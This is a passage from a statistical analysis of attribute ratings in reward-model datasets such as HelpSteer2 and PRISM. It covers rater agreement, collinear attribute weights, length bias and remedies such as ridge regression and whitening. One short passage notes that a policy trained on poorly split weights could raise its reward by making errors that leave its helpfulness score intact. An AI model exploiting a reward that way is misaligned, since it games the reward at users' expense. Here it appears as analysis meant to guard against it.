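| Attribute left out | Mean answer length (characters) | Reading grade level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,193 | 8.7 |
| Complexity | 1,143 | 8.0 |
| Verbosity | 1,022 | 8.3 |
| Helpfulness | 1,086 | 8.6 |

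Leaving out verbosity shortened the answers by 14% and also made them somewhat easier to read. Leaving out complexity lowered the reading level most and shortened the answers by only 4%. The two attributes seem to partly overlap but remain distinct. However, leaving out helpfulness shortened the answers by 9%, more than leaving out complexity did, and the paper gives no measure of how much these numbers vary between training runs.

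### How well raters agreed

A correlation can be low simply because the scores are noisy. Wang and colleagues measured the agreement between HelpSteer2's raters with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

O_ij is how often one rater gave score i and another gave score j to the same answer, and E_ij is how often that would happen by chance. A disagreement between scores of 0 and 4 counts sixteen times as much as one between 0 and 1. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

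| Attribute | First ratings | After clearer guidelines and quality checks | After the last filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

The kappa of 0.43 for coherence is partly a result of the high scores. When most answers get a 4, raters will often agree by chance, and kappa corrects for that. High scores can't explain the low agreement on complexity, which averages 1.7, although its scores don't vary much either. Raters agree much less on these two attributes than on helpfulness and correctness, so a reward model trained on them learns from noisier labels.

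Noise does not explain why complexity and helpfulness are only weakly related, however. If raters' errors on different attributes are independent, the highest correlation that two noisy scores can reach is about

$$r_{max} = \sqrt{\kappa_1\,\kappa_2}$$

Rating noise limits the observable correlation between complexity and helpfulness to 0.58 for single ratings, or about 0.80 if the published scores are averages of three ratings. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.18 by these limits gives 0.31 and 0.23, so the relation would still be fairly weak without the noise.

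For helpfulness and correctness, the same calculation gives a limit of 0.79 for single ratings and about 0.92 for averages of three, but the observed correlation is 0.94. The independence assumption must be wrong here, probably because a rater who is unusually generous about an answer's helpfulness is also generous about its correctness. This would be weak evidence by itself, because the excess over 0.92 is small and kappa is only a substitute for the reliability that the formula requires.

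The last column of the table is evidence that ratings of helpfulness and correctness overlap. The last filter was based only on disagreements about helpfulness, but it raised agreement on correctness by 0.078, almost as much as the 0.085 rise for helpfulness. Agreement on complexity and verbosity rose by about 0.01. So the answers that divided raters on helpfulness were mostly the same ones that divided them on correctness.

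### Why two scores might go together

A high correlation between two attributes can come from their definitions, from the rater or from the answers themselves.

The definitions may overlap, as they do for helpfulness and correctness, which are both scored lower when an answer leaves something out. Newer attribute lists also overlap. *PReMISE* (2026) draws up lists of attributes for existing preference datasets. Its list for HelpSteer3 includes "proper logic" under correctness and internal logical consistency under coherence, so an argument that contradicts itself could lose points on both.

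Raters may also let their overall impression of an answer influence every score, which psychologists call the halo effect. A rater who likes an answer gives it high marks even for qualities they barely considered. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) traces the evidence for halo in human ratings back to Thorndike in 1920 and Cooper in 1981. It follows the common advice to have a judge score one criterion at a time, whereas HelpSteer's raters scored all the attributes of an answer together. If they liked long answers, the halo effect would also raise those answers' scores for correctness and coherence, whose definitions don't reward length.

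Finally, the qualities may really occur together. A strong model's answers are both more accurate and clearer than a weak model's. This could account for some of the 0.94 correlation in HelpSteer2, whose answers come from models of very different sizes. It can't account for the 0.85 correlation in HelpSteer, where a single model wrote every answer, although differences in prompt difficulty could have much the same effect.

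The correlation alone is the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, someone has to change how the ratings are made.

| Explanation | What to change | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping definitions | Score accuracy and coverage separately | The correlation falls, even with the same raters |
| Overall impression | Have different people score different attributes | The correlation falls, even with the same definitions |
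| Qualities that occur together | Make both changes | The correlation stays high |

HelpSteer2 already has some of the data needed for these tests. Its raters ticked separate boxes for incorrect information and for missing key information, so a researcher with access to the boxes could check which of the two is more closely related to the helpfulness scores. Since several people rated each answer, the researcher could also correlate one rater's helpfulness scores with another's correctness scores. If that correlation were well below 0.94, the difference would have to come from the raters. It still might not be a halo effect, because one rater may have noticed a missing fact that the other didn't and rightly lowered both scores.

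Editing answers can test whether raters score attributes separately. If an editor makes one fact wrong in an otherwise good answer, the correctness score should fall but the coherence score should not. If coherence falls too, the rater is not scoring the two separately. Helpfulness is harder to test this way because a wrong answer is less useful, so even perfect raters' helpfulness and correctness scores would overlap somewhat.

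### Scores from language models

A language model can score more answers than a team of annotators can, and it can score each attribute in a separate request. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 score about 256,000 answers from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. GPT-4 saw four answers to a prompt at once and had to give a reason for each score. The main text reports no correlations among the four aspects to compare with HelpSteer's table.

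The design suggests that the named attributes overlap. The paper describes a helpful answer as one that is useful and correct, so helpfulness includes some of what truthfulness measures. The answers also came from 17 models, ranging from GPT-4 to small open models of the time, so many good qualities would have occurred together however the judge scored them. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a more recent dataset built along the same lines, the judge considers whether an answer's confidence matches its correctness when scoring honesty, so a confident false statement would lose points for both honesty and truthfulness.

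Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on the average of the four aspect scores and another on a single overall score from GPT-4. The first predicted human choices slightly better, with an average accuracy of 71.0% against 69.9%. The separate scores might contain separate information, but averaging four noisy measurements of the same thing also gives a more accurate result than a single measurement. Cui and colleagues add that GPT-4 gave the overall scores one answer at a time, without the other three answers for comparison.

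In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) had language model judges give an overall preference and a preference on each of five criteria. They then correlated each criterion with the overall score across the evaluated models and averaged the correlations over four judges.

| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.96 |
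| Correctness | 0.88 |
| Safety | 0.73 |
| Conciseness | 0.11 |

Conciseness overlaps less with the other attributes here, much as verbosity does in HelpSteer2. The other correlations are higher than HelpSteer's, but they are between the scores of whole models rather than single answers. Averaging over hundreds of answers removes most of the noise and leaves the general difference between strong and weak models.

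Feuer and colleagues also edited the answers of the best-scoring model, which gives a more direct test. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the model's overall score by 13%. Compressing each answer as far as possible, with instructions to keep the factual claims, lowered it by 63%, and giving the answers an obnoxious tone lowered it by 96%. Compression therefore lowered the score far more than the factual errors did, even though correctness had a correlation of 0.88 with the overall score and conciseness had almost none. One wrong fact may be a small flaw in a long answer, and extreme compression could make an answer hard to read. But the results show that an attribute's correlation with the overall score can be a poor guide to how much changing that attribute affects the score.

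Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, used edits to test the scores for separate qualities. To avoid confusion from vague definitions, they first sorted 11 common aspects of quality into a clear scheme. They then made 18 types of edit, each aimed at a particular aspect, and found that language models still confused the criteria. This suggests that overlapping definitions don't fully explain the confusion, at least for machine judges.

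Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly reaches a similar conclusion. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) examined popular judges on Arena-Hard Auto, the benchmark Feuer and colleagues had used, and found correlations above 0.93 between most criteria. In HelpSteer2, only helpfulness and correctness are known to be that closely correlated.

However, if a simple halo effect made the judge's overall impression colour every score, the scores should also predict the overall verdict well. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) reports how much of the variance in the verdict the criterion scores explain, allowing for curved relationships and interactions. The share ranges from 74% for GPT-4o-mini, about the same as for HelpSteer's human raters, down to 10% for a DeepSeek model. Most of the variation in the DeepSeek model's verdicts therefore comes from something other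 than the listed criteria.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a preregistered audit of essay scoring, leaves open whether machine judges suffer from halo more than people do. Its planned comparison of judges with trained human raters, made across different scoring schemes, suggested that the judges had at least as much halo as the humans. When both used the same scheme, no judge exceeded the more halo-prone of the two human raters. Arena-Hard's 0.93 and HelpSteer's figures also come from different schemes, with different criteria and different answers, so it would be risky to conclude from them that machine judges have more halo.

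High agreement with existing labels doesn't show that a judge measures the right quality. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports that judges blind to the quality in question still reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. It proposes testing judges with edits that should change a verdict and edits that should not.

Human choices can also depend on qualities that HelpSteer's five attributes miss. *PersonaFeedback* (2025) had people choose the answer that better suited a particular user, and used a reward model to estimate the five attributes for each answer. The choices correlated only weakly with any of them. On the easy comparisons, which often paired a personalised answer with a general one, the chosen answer usually had the higher verbosity score. An analyst with only the five attributes might have concluded that people wanted wordier answers, when they had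 been asked to pick the one that better suited the user.

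## What overlap does to attribute weights

An attribute weight is the number that multiplies an attribute's score when someone combines several scores into one. Developers sometimes choose weights by testing combinations on a benchmark, as Wang and colleagues did for HelpSteer2. An analyst who wants to know what raters care about usually estimates the weights by regression, which finds the weighted sum of attribute scores that best predicts the raters' overall preference. If two attributes overlap as much as helpfulness and correctness do in HelpSteer2, the sum may predict preference well while the individual weights are badly wrong.

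### Two overlapping attributes

Suppose that every answer has an overall preference score y, a helpfulness score h and a correctness score c, all standardised (rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1). The regression model is

$$y = b_h h + b_c c + e$$

where b_h and b_c are the weights and e is the part of y that the two attributes fail to predict. The usual method, least squares, makes the average of e² as small as possible, which leaves e uncorrelated with both attributes. Multiplying the equation by h and averaging over all answers therefore gives the correlation of helpfulness with preference. Doing the same with c gives the correlation for correctness:

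$$r_{yh} = b_h + r\,b_c \qquad\qquad r_{yc} = r\,b_h + b_c$$

Here r is the correlation between the two attributes. Each attribute's correlation with preference includes a share of the other's weight. Solving for the weights gives

$$b_h = \frac{r_{yh} - r\,r_{yc}}{1 - r^2} \qquad\qquad b_c = \frac{r_{yc} - r\,r_{yh}}{1 - r^2}$$

Without overlap, each weight is the attribute's correlation with preference. As r approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero, so small changes in the correlations produce large changes in the weights.

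The same denominator affects precision. Overlap multiplies the variance of each estimated weight (how much it would vary from one sample of answers to the next) by the variance inflation factor:

$$\text{VIF} = \frac{1}{1 - r^2}$$

In HelpSteer2, helpfulness and correctness correlate at 0.943, so the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − r²), is 9.0. The standard error of each attribute's weight is the square root of its variance, so it is three times what it would be if the two attributes were uncorrelated. With more than two attributes, r² becomes the share of one attribute's variance that all the others together account for.

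Partial regression also gives b_h, the weight on helpfulness. The analyst predicts helpfulness from correctness, subtracts the prediction from the actual helpfulness rating, and regresses preference on the remainder. The slope is exactly b_h. At r = 0.943, the remainder has only 11% of the original variance in helpfulness, so b_h depends entirely on that 11%.

On HelpSteer2's scale from 0 to 4, the remainder has a standard deviation of about 0.42 points. If the published scores are averages of three ratings, the agreement figures given earlier imply a rating error of nearly 0.4 points in helpfulness alone. Some of that error also affects the correctness score and cancels out, but a good part of the remainder is probably noise.

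Overlap does not make everything about the weights uncertain. Adding and subtracting the two equations for the correlations gives

$$b_h + b_c = \frac{r_{yh} + r_{yc}}{1 + r} \qquad\qquad b_h - b_c = \frac{r_{yh} - r_{yc}}{1 - r}$$

Estimating the sum of the two weights means dividing by 1 + r = 1.943, while estimating their difference means dividing by 1 − r = 0.057. The variance of the estimated difference is therefore (1 + r)/(1 − r), or about 34, times that of the estimated sum. The data show fairly precisely how much preference rises when both attributes rise together, but they provide little information about how much of that rise is due to each attribute.

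In the following example, every correlation except r is invented. The two columns differ only in the correlation between preference and correctness, which is slightly stronger in the second.

| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of preference with helpfulness | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Correlation of preference with correctness | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Weight on helpfulness | 1.16 | 0.48 |
| Weight on correctness | −0.59 | 0.13 |
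| Sum of the weights | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Share of variance in preference accounted for | 40% | 36% |

Raising one correlation by 0.08 more than halves the weight on helpfulness and makes the weight on correctness positive. The sum hardly changes.

### What a negative weight means

In the first case, answers that score higher on correctness do tend to be preferred, with a correlation of 0.50. The weight of −0.59 doesn't contradict this, because it applies to comparisons between answers with the same helpfulness score.

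Helpfulness is an overall judgment, so it already includes most of the credit for being correct. If two answers get the same helpfulness score but one has more errors, something else must have made up for them, such as a friendlier tone or more detail. If raters like those things even more than the helpfulness score reflects, the answer with more errors will tend to win the comparison, and correctness will get a negative weight.

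By the formula for b_c, the weight on correctness is negative whenever the correlation between correctness and preference is below r × r_yh, which is 0.57 in the example. The threshold can be much higher in real data. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues found that the preference between two answers correlates at 0.90 with the difference in their helpfulness scores. If differences in helpfulness and correctness are as closely related as the scores themselves, differences in correctness would need a correlation with preference above 0.85 to get a positive weight.

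*Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026) had three language models score student work on several dimensions, then used regression to predict the instructors' grades from those scores. DeepSeek's scores for terminology and clarity had a correlation of 0.65 with the grades but a regression coefficient of −0.12. This sign reversal probably comes from overlap between the dimensions, not from instructors marking students down for clear writing. The dimensions correlated with one another at 0.82 to 0.99, and the scores for coverage and for reasoning correlated with the grades more strongly than those for terminology and clarity.

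Checking the variance inflation factor would not have revealed this problem. Many analysts start to worry when the factor exceeds 5, and it was 3.4 for DeepSeek's terminology scores. The reversed coefficient was also statistically significant (p = 0.001). The highest factor, 44.6, was for Qwen's coverage scores, whose coefficient was positive. The factor measures how imprecise a weight is, so it does not identify weights that are precise but easy to misread.

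Wrong-looking weights often go unnoticed because they predict well. On answers like those in the invented example, the predictions from the two columns' weights have a correlation of 0.93 with each other. They disagree only about answers on which helpfulness and correctness come apart:

| Answer, in standard deviations from the mean | Prediction, first case | Prediction, second case |
|---|---|---|
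| Helpfulness +1, correctness +1 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Helpfulness +1, correctness −1 | 1.75 | 0.35 |

The gap between the two standardised scores has a standard deviation of 0.34, so the second answer's gap is almost six standard deviations from typical. The analyst will almost never see an answer like it in the data or in held-out answers from the same source.

Training a policy on the formula could produce them. With the first case's weights, an answer that keeps its helpfulness score but becomes one standard deviation less correct gains 0.59 in reward. A policy could therefore increase its reward by making mistakes that don't lower its helpfulness score. The split between the two weights matters to a developer who uses them as a reward, though an analyst who only wants to predict preferences on similar data can mostly ignore it.

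### Leaving length out

So far the problem has been imprecision. Leaving out a variable that affects preference causes a different problem, which statisticians call omitted-variable bias. Suppose that preference depends on helpfulness with weight b_h and on length with weight b_L, but that the analyst includes only helpfulness. The estimated weight is then, on average,

$$\tilde b_h = b_h + b_L\,\rho$$

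where ρ is the correlation between helpfulness and length. The effect of length doesn't disappear from the results. It is added to the weight of the attribute in proportion to the correlation.

If length had a weight of 0.3, its correlation of 0.20 with helpfulness in HelpSteer would add only 0.06 to the weight on helpfulness, and the correlation of 0.08 in HelpSteer2 would add less than 0.03. But with several attributes in the regression, the added amounts depend on the weights from predicting length with all of them, and overlap among the attributes can make those weights large.

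Suppose that length correlates at 0.20 with helpfulness and 0.10 with correctness, and that the two attributes again correlate at 0.943. Predicting length from both gives weights of 0.95 on helpfulness and −0.80 on correctness. With b_L still at 0.3, leaving length out adds 0.29 to the weight on helpfulness and subtracts 0.24 from the weight on correctness. If raters really gave each attribute a weight of 0.30, the analyst would find 0.59 and 0.06, and would probably report that raters care a lot about helpfulness and hardly at all about correctness. The bias is large even though neither attribute correlates strongly with length, because the small difference between their correlations with length is divided by the small denominator.

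More data reduces the imprecision but not the bias. The next table continues the example under the assumption that 60% of the variance in preference remains unexplained.

| Answers | Standard error of a weight, no overlap | Standard error at r = 0.943 | Bias in the helpfulness weight from omitting length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.29 |

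Collinearity reduces precision in the same way as a shortage of data. With a variance inflation factor of 9, an analyst needs nine times as many answers to reach the same precision as with uncorrelated attributes. Omitting length, by contrast, biases the estimated weights, and collecting more answers narrows the margin of error without removing the bias.

Measuring length and including it in the regression corrects the bias well if length isn't too closely related to the attributes. Chen and colleagues report that in PRISM, which model wrote an answer and where it appeared on the screen accounted for 19.5% of the variance in ratings within a conversation. Adding text measures of the seven surveyed qualities raised this to 22.6%. Adding length and the other four unsurveyed features instead raised it to 23.1%, and adding both groups raised it to 25.6%. Each group contributed nearly as much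 after the other as it did alone, so a regression can separate the two groups fairly easily.

Perceived qualities are harder to separate from length. Chen and colleagues found that participants perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, and as covering more viewpoints. An analyst who used those perceptions as attributes and omitted length would therefore attribute some of its effect to factuality. (Whether that would be a mistake depends on why longer answers seem more factual, which is a causal question.)

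Even a dataset with a verbosity score may not solve this. The regression in the HelpSteer paper includes verbosity but not measured length, which could have a separate effect.

### Published weights

That regression, in which Wang and colleagues predicted helpfulness from the other four attributes, shows how poorly an attribute's correlation with helpfulness predicts its weight. The published figures imply that correctness and coherence correlate at between about 0.7 and 0.8 in HelpSteer. Putting values consistent with those figures into the two-attribute formula gives a standardised weight of 0.80 to 0.92 for correctness and −0.09 to 0.07 for coherence.

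So although coherence correlates at 0.63 with helpfulness, these figures don't show whether its weight is positive or negative. Wang and colleagues report that every attribute contributes significantly, but that doesn't settle the question because a significant contribution can be negative. The full regression also includes complexity and verbosity, which would change the range of possible weights somewhat.

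The weights that NVIDIA recommends for its reward models come from a different procedure. The public documentation pages for Llama3-70B-SteerLM-RM and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward each list a set of weights. NVIDIA trained both models on HelpSteer2, and the Llama weights are the ones given earlier.

| Attribute | Llama 3 70B | Nemotron-4 340B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Correctness | 0.80 | 0.74 |
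| Coherence | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Complexity | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Verbosity | −0.40 | −0.33 |

Four of the five weights differ by 0.08 or less, but the weight on helpfulness is less than half as large for Nemotron. Helpfulness is the attribute with the closest substitute, so lowering its weight changes few rankings as long as the weight on correctness stays high. The training data and the attributes are also the same, so the lower weight is weak evidence that the makers of Nemotron care less about helpfulness.

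Overlap probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because it should leave the sum of the two weights fairly stable, but the sum falls from 1.45 to 1.04. The base models also differ, and a search that selects weights by benchmark accuracy can end at any of several combinations that score about equally well.

Complexity and verbosity fit the expected pattern better. In both columns their weights have opposite signs and add up to nearly the same value, 0.15 and 0.14. If the two attributes rise together, as they do in the sample answers from the rating guidelines, the bonus for complexity and the penalty for verbosity largely cancel. Establishing this would take more than two models and a check of the correlation between the two attributes in HelpSteer2 itself. Still, it would be unwise to read the verbosity weight of −0.40 by itself as the effect of wordiness.

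These weights also don't measure how much raters value each attribute. Wang and colleagues tuned the first three Llama weights on RewardBench, so those three reflect that benchmark's tasks and labels. The weights also multiply raw scores, whose spreads differ. In HelpSteer2, the standard deviation is 1.27 for helpfulness and 0.65 for coherence. With a weight of 0.45, a typical difference in coherence therefore affects the reward only about half as much, relative to helpfulness, as it would if the two spreads were equal.

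Overlap can also make one flaw count twice. If a missing fact lowers both the correctness and helpfulness ratings by one point, the reward falls by 1.45 with the Llama weights, compared with 0.45 for a one-point drop in coherence. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) describes the same problem in rubrics that weight all criteria equally. In its example, an answer that only makes a recommendation outscores one that explains both benefits and drawbacks, because three overlapping criteria reward the recommendation.

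The two sets of weights would give a policy different incentives. If one answer scores 3 for helpfulness and 4 for correctness, and another scores 4 and 3 with all else equal, the more correct answer's reward is higher by 0.15 with the Llama weights and by 0.44 with the Nemotron weights. Because developers can rescale a reward, it is more useful to compare this gap with the reward for gaining a point on both attributes. The gap is 10% of that reward with the Llama weights and 42% with the Nemotron weights.

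### Weights for individual raters

Overlap harms weight estimates most when there are few judgements, and one person provides very few. A typical PRISM participant has six conversations with 3.7 rated answers each, or about 22 in total. Comparing ratings only within conversations uses one degree of freedom per conversation, which leaves about 16.

With 16 effective observations and three quarters of the variance unexplained, a standardised weight has a standard error of about 0.22 even if the attributes don't overlap. The average weight on length in Chen and colleagues' data was 0.23 standard deviations of a person's ratings per standard deviation of length. A typical participant's estimate could therefore easily be zero or double the average by chance. For two attributes that overlap as much as helpfulness and correctness do in HelpSteer2, the standard error would be about 0.65.

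This kind of overlap is likely in PRISM. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), which introduced the data, reports that participants' ratings of fluency, factuality and helpfulness were strongly related. With only a handful of ratings, it would be hard to distinguish people who asked for "helpful" answers from people who asked for "factual" ones.

Chen and colleagues tested how reproducible individual weights were. They randomly split each participant's conversations into two halves and estimated the weights separately in each. The correlation between halves averaged 0.021 across 12 features, while the reasons participants gave for their choices correlated at 0.55 to 0.76.

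This doesn't contradict the stable differences between people mentioned earlier. The statistical model that found them estimated the spread of weights across all participants at once, with a standard deviation of 0.17 for length. If the weights follow a normal distribution, about one person in eleven has a negative weight on length. Chen and colleagues also simulated data with differences of this size and got correlations between halves of only 0.006 to 0.044. Even with the differences doubled, the highest correlation was 0.133. Low reproducibility is therefore expected with so few conversations. The weight a person gives to a feature also changed from one conversation to the next, and the rough standard error above doesn't include that variation.

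The evidence for stable differences depends on that model, however. A method with fewer assumptions gave an interval for length that included zero.

Giving each person their own attribute weights did little to improve predictions of their choices. A model with shared weights correctly ordered 65.8% of held-out pairs. Personal weights, pulled toward the shared ones to reduce noise, lowered this by 0.02 percentage points, while a better model without personal information raised it by 1.11 points. Personal weights did slightly improve predictions of the ratings themselves.

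### Statistical remedies

Ridge regression, a common remedy for collinearity, adds a penalty on large weights. It minimises

$$\overline{e^2} + \lambda\,(b_h^2 + b_c^2)$$

where the bar means the average over answers and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For standardised attributes, this replaces each 1 that multiplies an attribute's own weight in the two equations above with 1 + λ. The sum of the weights then has 1 + r + λ as its denominator, and the difference has 1 − r + λ. With λ = 0.2, the sum shrinks by 9% and the difference by 78%. Ridge regression therefore mostly changes the split between the two attributes, which is the part the data determine poorly.

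The table shows the results of applying ridge and two simpler remedies to the invented example. Each cell gives the weights on helpfulness and correctness, followed by the share of variance explained.

| Method | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 1.16 and −0.59 (40%) | 0.48 and 0.13 (36%) |
| Ridge, λ = 0.2 | 0.45 and 0.06 (34%) | 0.31 and 0.24 (36%) |
| Merge the two attributes | 0.28 and 0.28 (31%) | 0.30 and 0.30 (36%) |
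| Keep only helpfulness | 0.60 and 0 (36%) | 0.60 and 0 (36%) |

In the second case, all four methods predict equally well, so the data give no reason to prefer one set of weights over another. In the first case, ridge and merging lose some accuracy. If the correlations come from 10,000 answers, the difference between 0.60 and 0.50 is almost certainly real, and a penalty of 0.2 discards information. With 20 answers, the difference might well be noise.

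The ridge weights look more sensible than 1.16 and −0.59, but that's partly because the penalty favours similar weights for overlapping attributes. It shrinks noise, real differences in what raters want and the bias from omitting length, without distinguishing between them. Choosing λ by accuracy on held-out data doesn't fully solve this, since held-out answers with the same overlap rarely reveal a wrong split of weight between the attributes.

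Merging two scores makes sense when they measure nearly the same thing, but correlated criteria can still affect a decision in different ways. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) examined five criteria whose correlations ranged from 0.45 to 0.74, and suggests that they reflect only two or three underlying factors. Yet each criterion contributed separately to the decision to accept a piece of work, three of them mainly because a low score could block acceptance by itself. Averaging the scores would let a high score on one criterion make up for a failure on another.

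Dropping every attribute except helpfulness avoids the need for weights. In the HelpSteer2-Preference paper, Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on all five attributes and another only on helpfulness. The helpfulness model scored 93.0% on RewardBench and the five-attribute model scored 92.4%, a small difference on 2,985 tasks. On the benchmark's subset of difficult chat comparisons, the five-attribute model did slightly better, with 85.5% against 84.2%. The extra scores seem to make little difference to accuracy. But any credit that raters gave for length remains part of the helpfulness score, and the developer loses the other scores that might have helped to detect it.

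A weaker option is to run a separate regression for each attribute. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) did this because its measures of AI teammates were too strongly correlated for a stable joint fit. The separate estimates are stable, but each includes part of the effect of every attribute left out. They can show which attributes correlate with preference, but not how much each matters when the others are held constant.

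### Separating what two attributes share

Another approach is to subtract from one attribute whatever the other predicts, so that the two no longer correlate. The result depends on which attribute the analyst leaves unadjusted. In the first invented case, the two attributes together explain 40% of the variance in preference. If the analyst leaves helpfulness unadjusted, it gets 36% and correctness gets 4%. If the analyst leaves correctness unadjusted, it gets 25% and helpfulness gets 15%. The choice matters even more for HelpSteer's coherence attribute, which adds almost nothing once correctness is known.

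An analyst can avoid choosing an order by removing the shared part from both attributes. *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (2025) did something like this to compare reasoning with nuance, and found that their independent parts predicted the highest-scoring answer about equally well. Neither attribute then gets credit for what they share, which may be most of what raters respond to.

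Attributes that overlap strongly can still carry separate information, given enough ratings to average over. In PRISM, people who said they valued a quality favoured the models that others had found strong on it. The seven perceived qualities had a mean correlation of 0.92 with one another across the 21 models, yet Chen and colleagues still found this effect after removing the models' general perceived quality. The effect was smaller but well above its standard error (0.29, with a standard error of 0.08).

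Another option is to compute uncorrelated dimensions directly. For two standardised attributes, the standard method, principal component analysis, gives their sum and their difference. With r = 0.943, the sum has 97% of the total variance and could reasonably be called general quality. The difference, which is high for answers that are more helpful than correct, has no obvious name. With ten or twenty attributes, most of the dimensions would be mixtures that nobody had asked raters to judge. A weight on such a dimension may be well estimated, but it doesn't measure how much raters value correctness.

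Whitening replaces each score with an uncorrelated version that stays as close as possible to the original, which is meant to let each attribute keep its name. This shrinks what the scores share and magnifies their differences. For two attributes correlated at r = 0.943, the differences are magnified about six times relative to the sum. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026), which applies whitening to several rewards in policy training, warns that when two rewards are near-duplicates with unequal weights, whitening reverses the one with the lighter weight. It suggests merging such rewards or leaving them unwhitened, but notes that this advice is untested.

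Symmetric whitening turns NVIDIA's published Llama weights of 0.65 for helpfulness and 0.80 for correctness into effective weights of 0.21 and 0.83. It turns the Nemotron weights of 0.30 and 0.74 into −0.55 and 1.29. A developer who whitened the Nemotron scores to avoid counting helpfulness and correctness twice would therefore penalise helpfulness.

*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) proposes removing redundant rubric criteria and reweighting the rest so that groups of correlated criteria don't dominate. This addresses double counting, but someone still has to decide whether two correlated criteria are redundant.

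### Collecting answers on which the attributes differ

All these methods rely on the existing ratings, which lack information about how raters judge answers that are strong on one attribute and weak on the other. The most direct way to get that information is to collect ratings of more such answers. An editor could put a factual error into an otherwise useful answer, or write an accurate answer that misses what the user wanted. If adding these answers lowered the correlation from 0.943 to 0.5, the variance inflation factor would fall from 9.0 to 1.3. Each answer would then provide about as much information for estimating a separate weight as seven of the original ones.

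The same approach works for length. Pairs of equally correct answers that differ in length show how raters respond to the extra words, and pairs of equally long answers that differ in correctness show how they respond to errors. An analyst can also select such pairs from existing data using the attribute scores and lengths. Unlike selecting pairs by which answer won, selecting them by their attributes generally doesn't bias the weights, as long as the regression correctly describes how attributes relate to preference.

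*What Makes a Good Response?* (2026), a study of answers in qualitative interviews, reduced overlap by choosing distinct attributes from the start. The variance inflation factors were low, and relevance to the research question remained by far the most important predictor when the researchers repeated the labelling with a different judge model and with other prompts. HelpSteer's attributes would be harder to separate this way, since a wrong answer is also less helpful. Scoring usefulness apart from accuracy would lower the correlation, but the weight would then apply to a narrower quality than what HelpSteer calls helpfulness.

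## Deciding whether length is a bias or part of quality

A developer who finds that longer answers get higher rewards has to decide whether to remove the pattern. The right choice depends on what made the answers long and what raters liked about them.

| Relation between length and ratings | Example | Is it right to control for length? |
|---|---|---|
| Raters reward length itself | Of two answers with the same content, the wordier one wins | Yes |
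| Useful detail makes an answer both longer and better | A recipe includes the oven temperature and a fix for wet dough | No, unless the analyst also holds detail constant |
| The prompt calls for a long answer | One user wants an essay, another wants a date | No, compare answers to the same prompt instead |
| Padding adds length and nothing else | The last paragraph repeats the first | Only if raters reward the padding |

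In the recipe example, detail is a confounder because it raises both the length and the rating. A cook who prefers the longer recipe may not care about length at all, and a penalty on length would remove some of the credit the recipe gets for including the oven temperature.

Comparing answers to the same prompt controls for the differences between prompts that ask for an essay and prompts that ask for a date, but it doesn't make the same per-word penalty suitable for both. A penalty strong enough to stop a model from writing three paragraphs when asked for a date might also make it stop halfway through an essay.

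If raters ignore padding, their ratings need no correction for it. If they dislike it, they already rate padded responses lower, and a length penalty would penalise the padding a second time. If they like it, they are rewarding length itself.

### A worked example

Suppose an answer's true rating is 0.5 × detail and its length is 2 × detail + padding, with all quantities measured from their averages. Detail and padding are independent, and each has a variance of 1. In this example, raters ignore length.

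The covariance of rating and length is 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the variance of length is 4 + 1 = 5. Regressing rating on length therefore gives a slope of 1/5 = 0.2, although length has no effect of its own. Subtracting 0.2 × length from the rating leaves

$$0.5\,d - 0.2\,(2d + p) = 0.1\,d - 0.2\,p$$

with d for detail and p for padding. The corrected rating has no correlation with length, so by that test the correction worked perfectly. But four-fifths of the reward for detail is gone, and padding, which raters didn't mind, now carries a penalty. The correlation of the rating with detail has fallen from 1 to 0.45. If the three quantities are normally distributed, the corrected rating picks the more detailed of two random answers only 65% of the time. A policy trained on it would gain twice as much by cutting a unit of padding as by adding a unit of detail.

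The correction removes a share of the reward for detail equal to detail's share of the variance in length, which is 4 out of 5 here. If padding had a variance of 16 instead of 1, the slope would be 0.05 and the correction would remove only a fifth of that reward. So subtracting length does the least harm when most of the variation in length comes from padding.

The slope of 0.2 doesn't reveal what raters reward. Three different kinds of rater would produce it:

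| How raters score answers | Slope on length | Effect of length itself | What remains after subtracting 0.2 × length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 × detail | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 × detail − 0.2 × padding |
| 0.25 × detail + 0.1 × length | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 × detail − 0.1 × padding |
| 0.2 × length | 0.2 | 0.2 | Nothing |

The full subtraction is right only for raters who score nothing but length. For the mixed raters, half of it would have been right.

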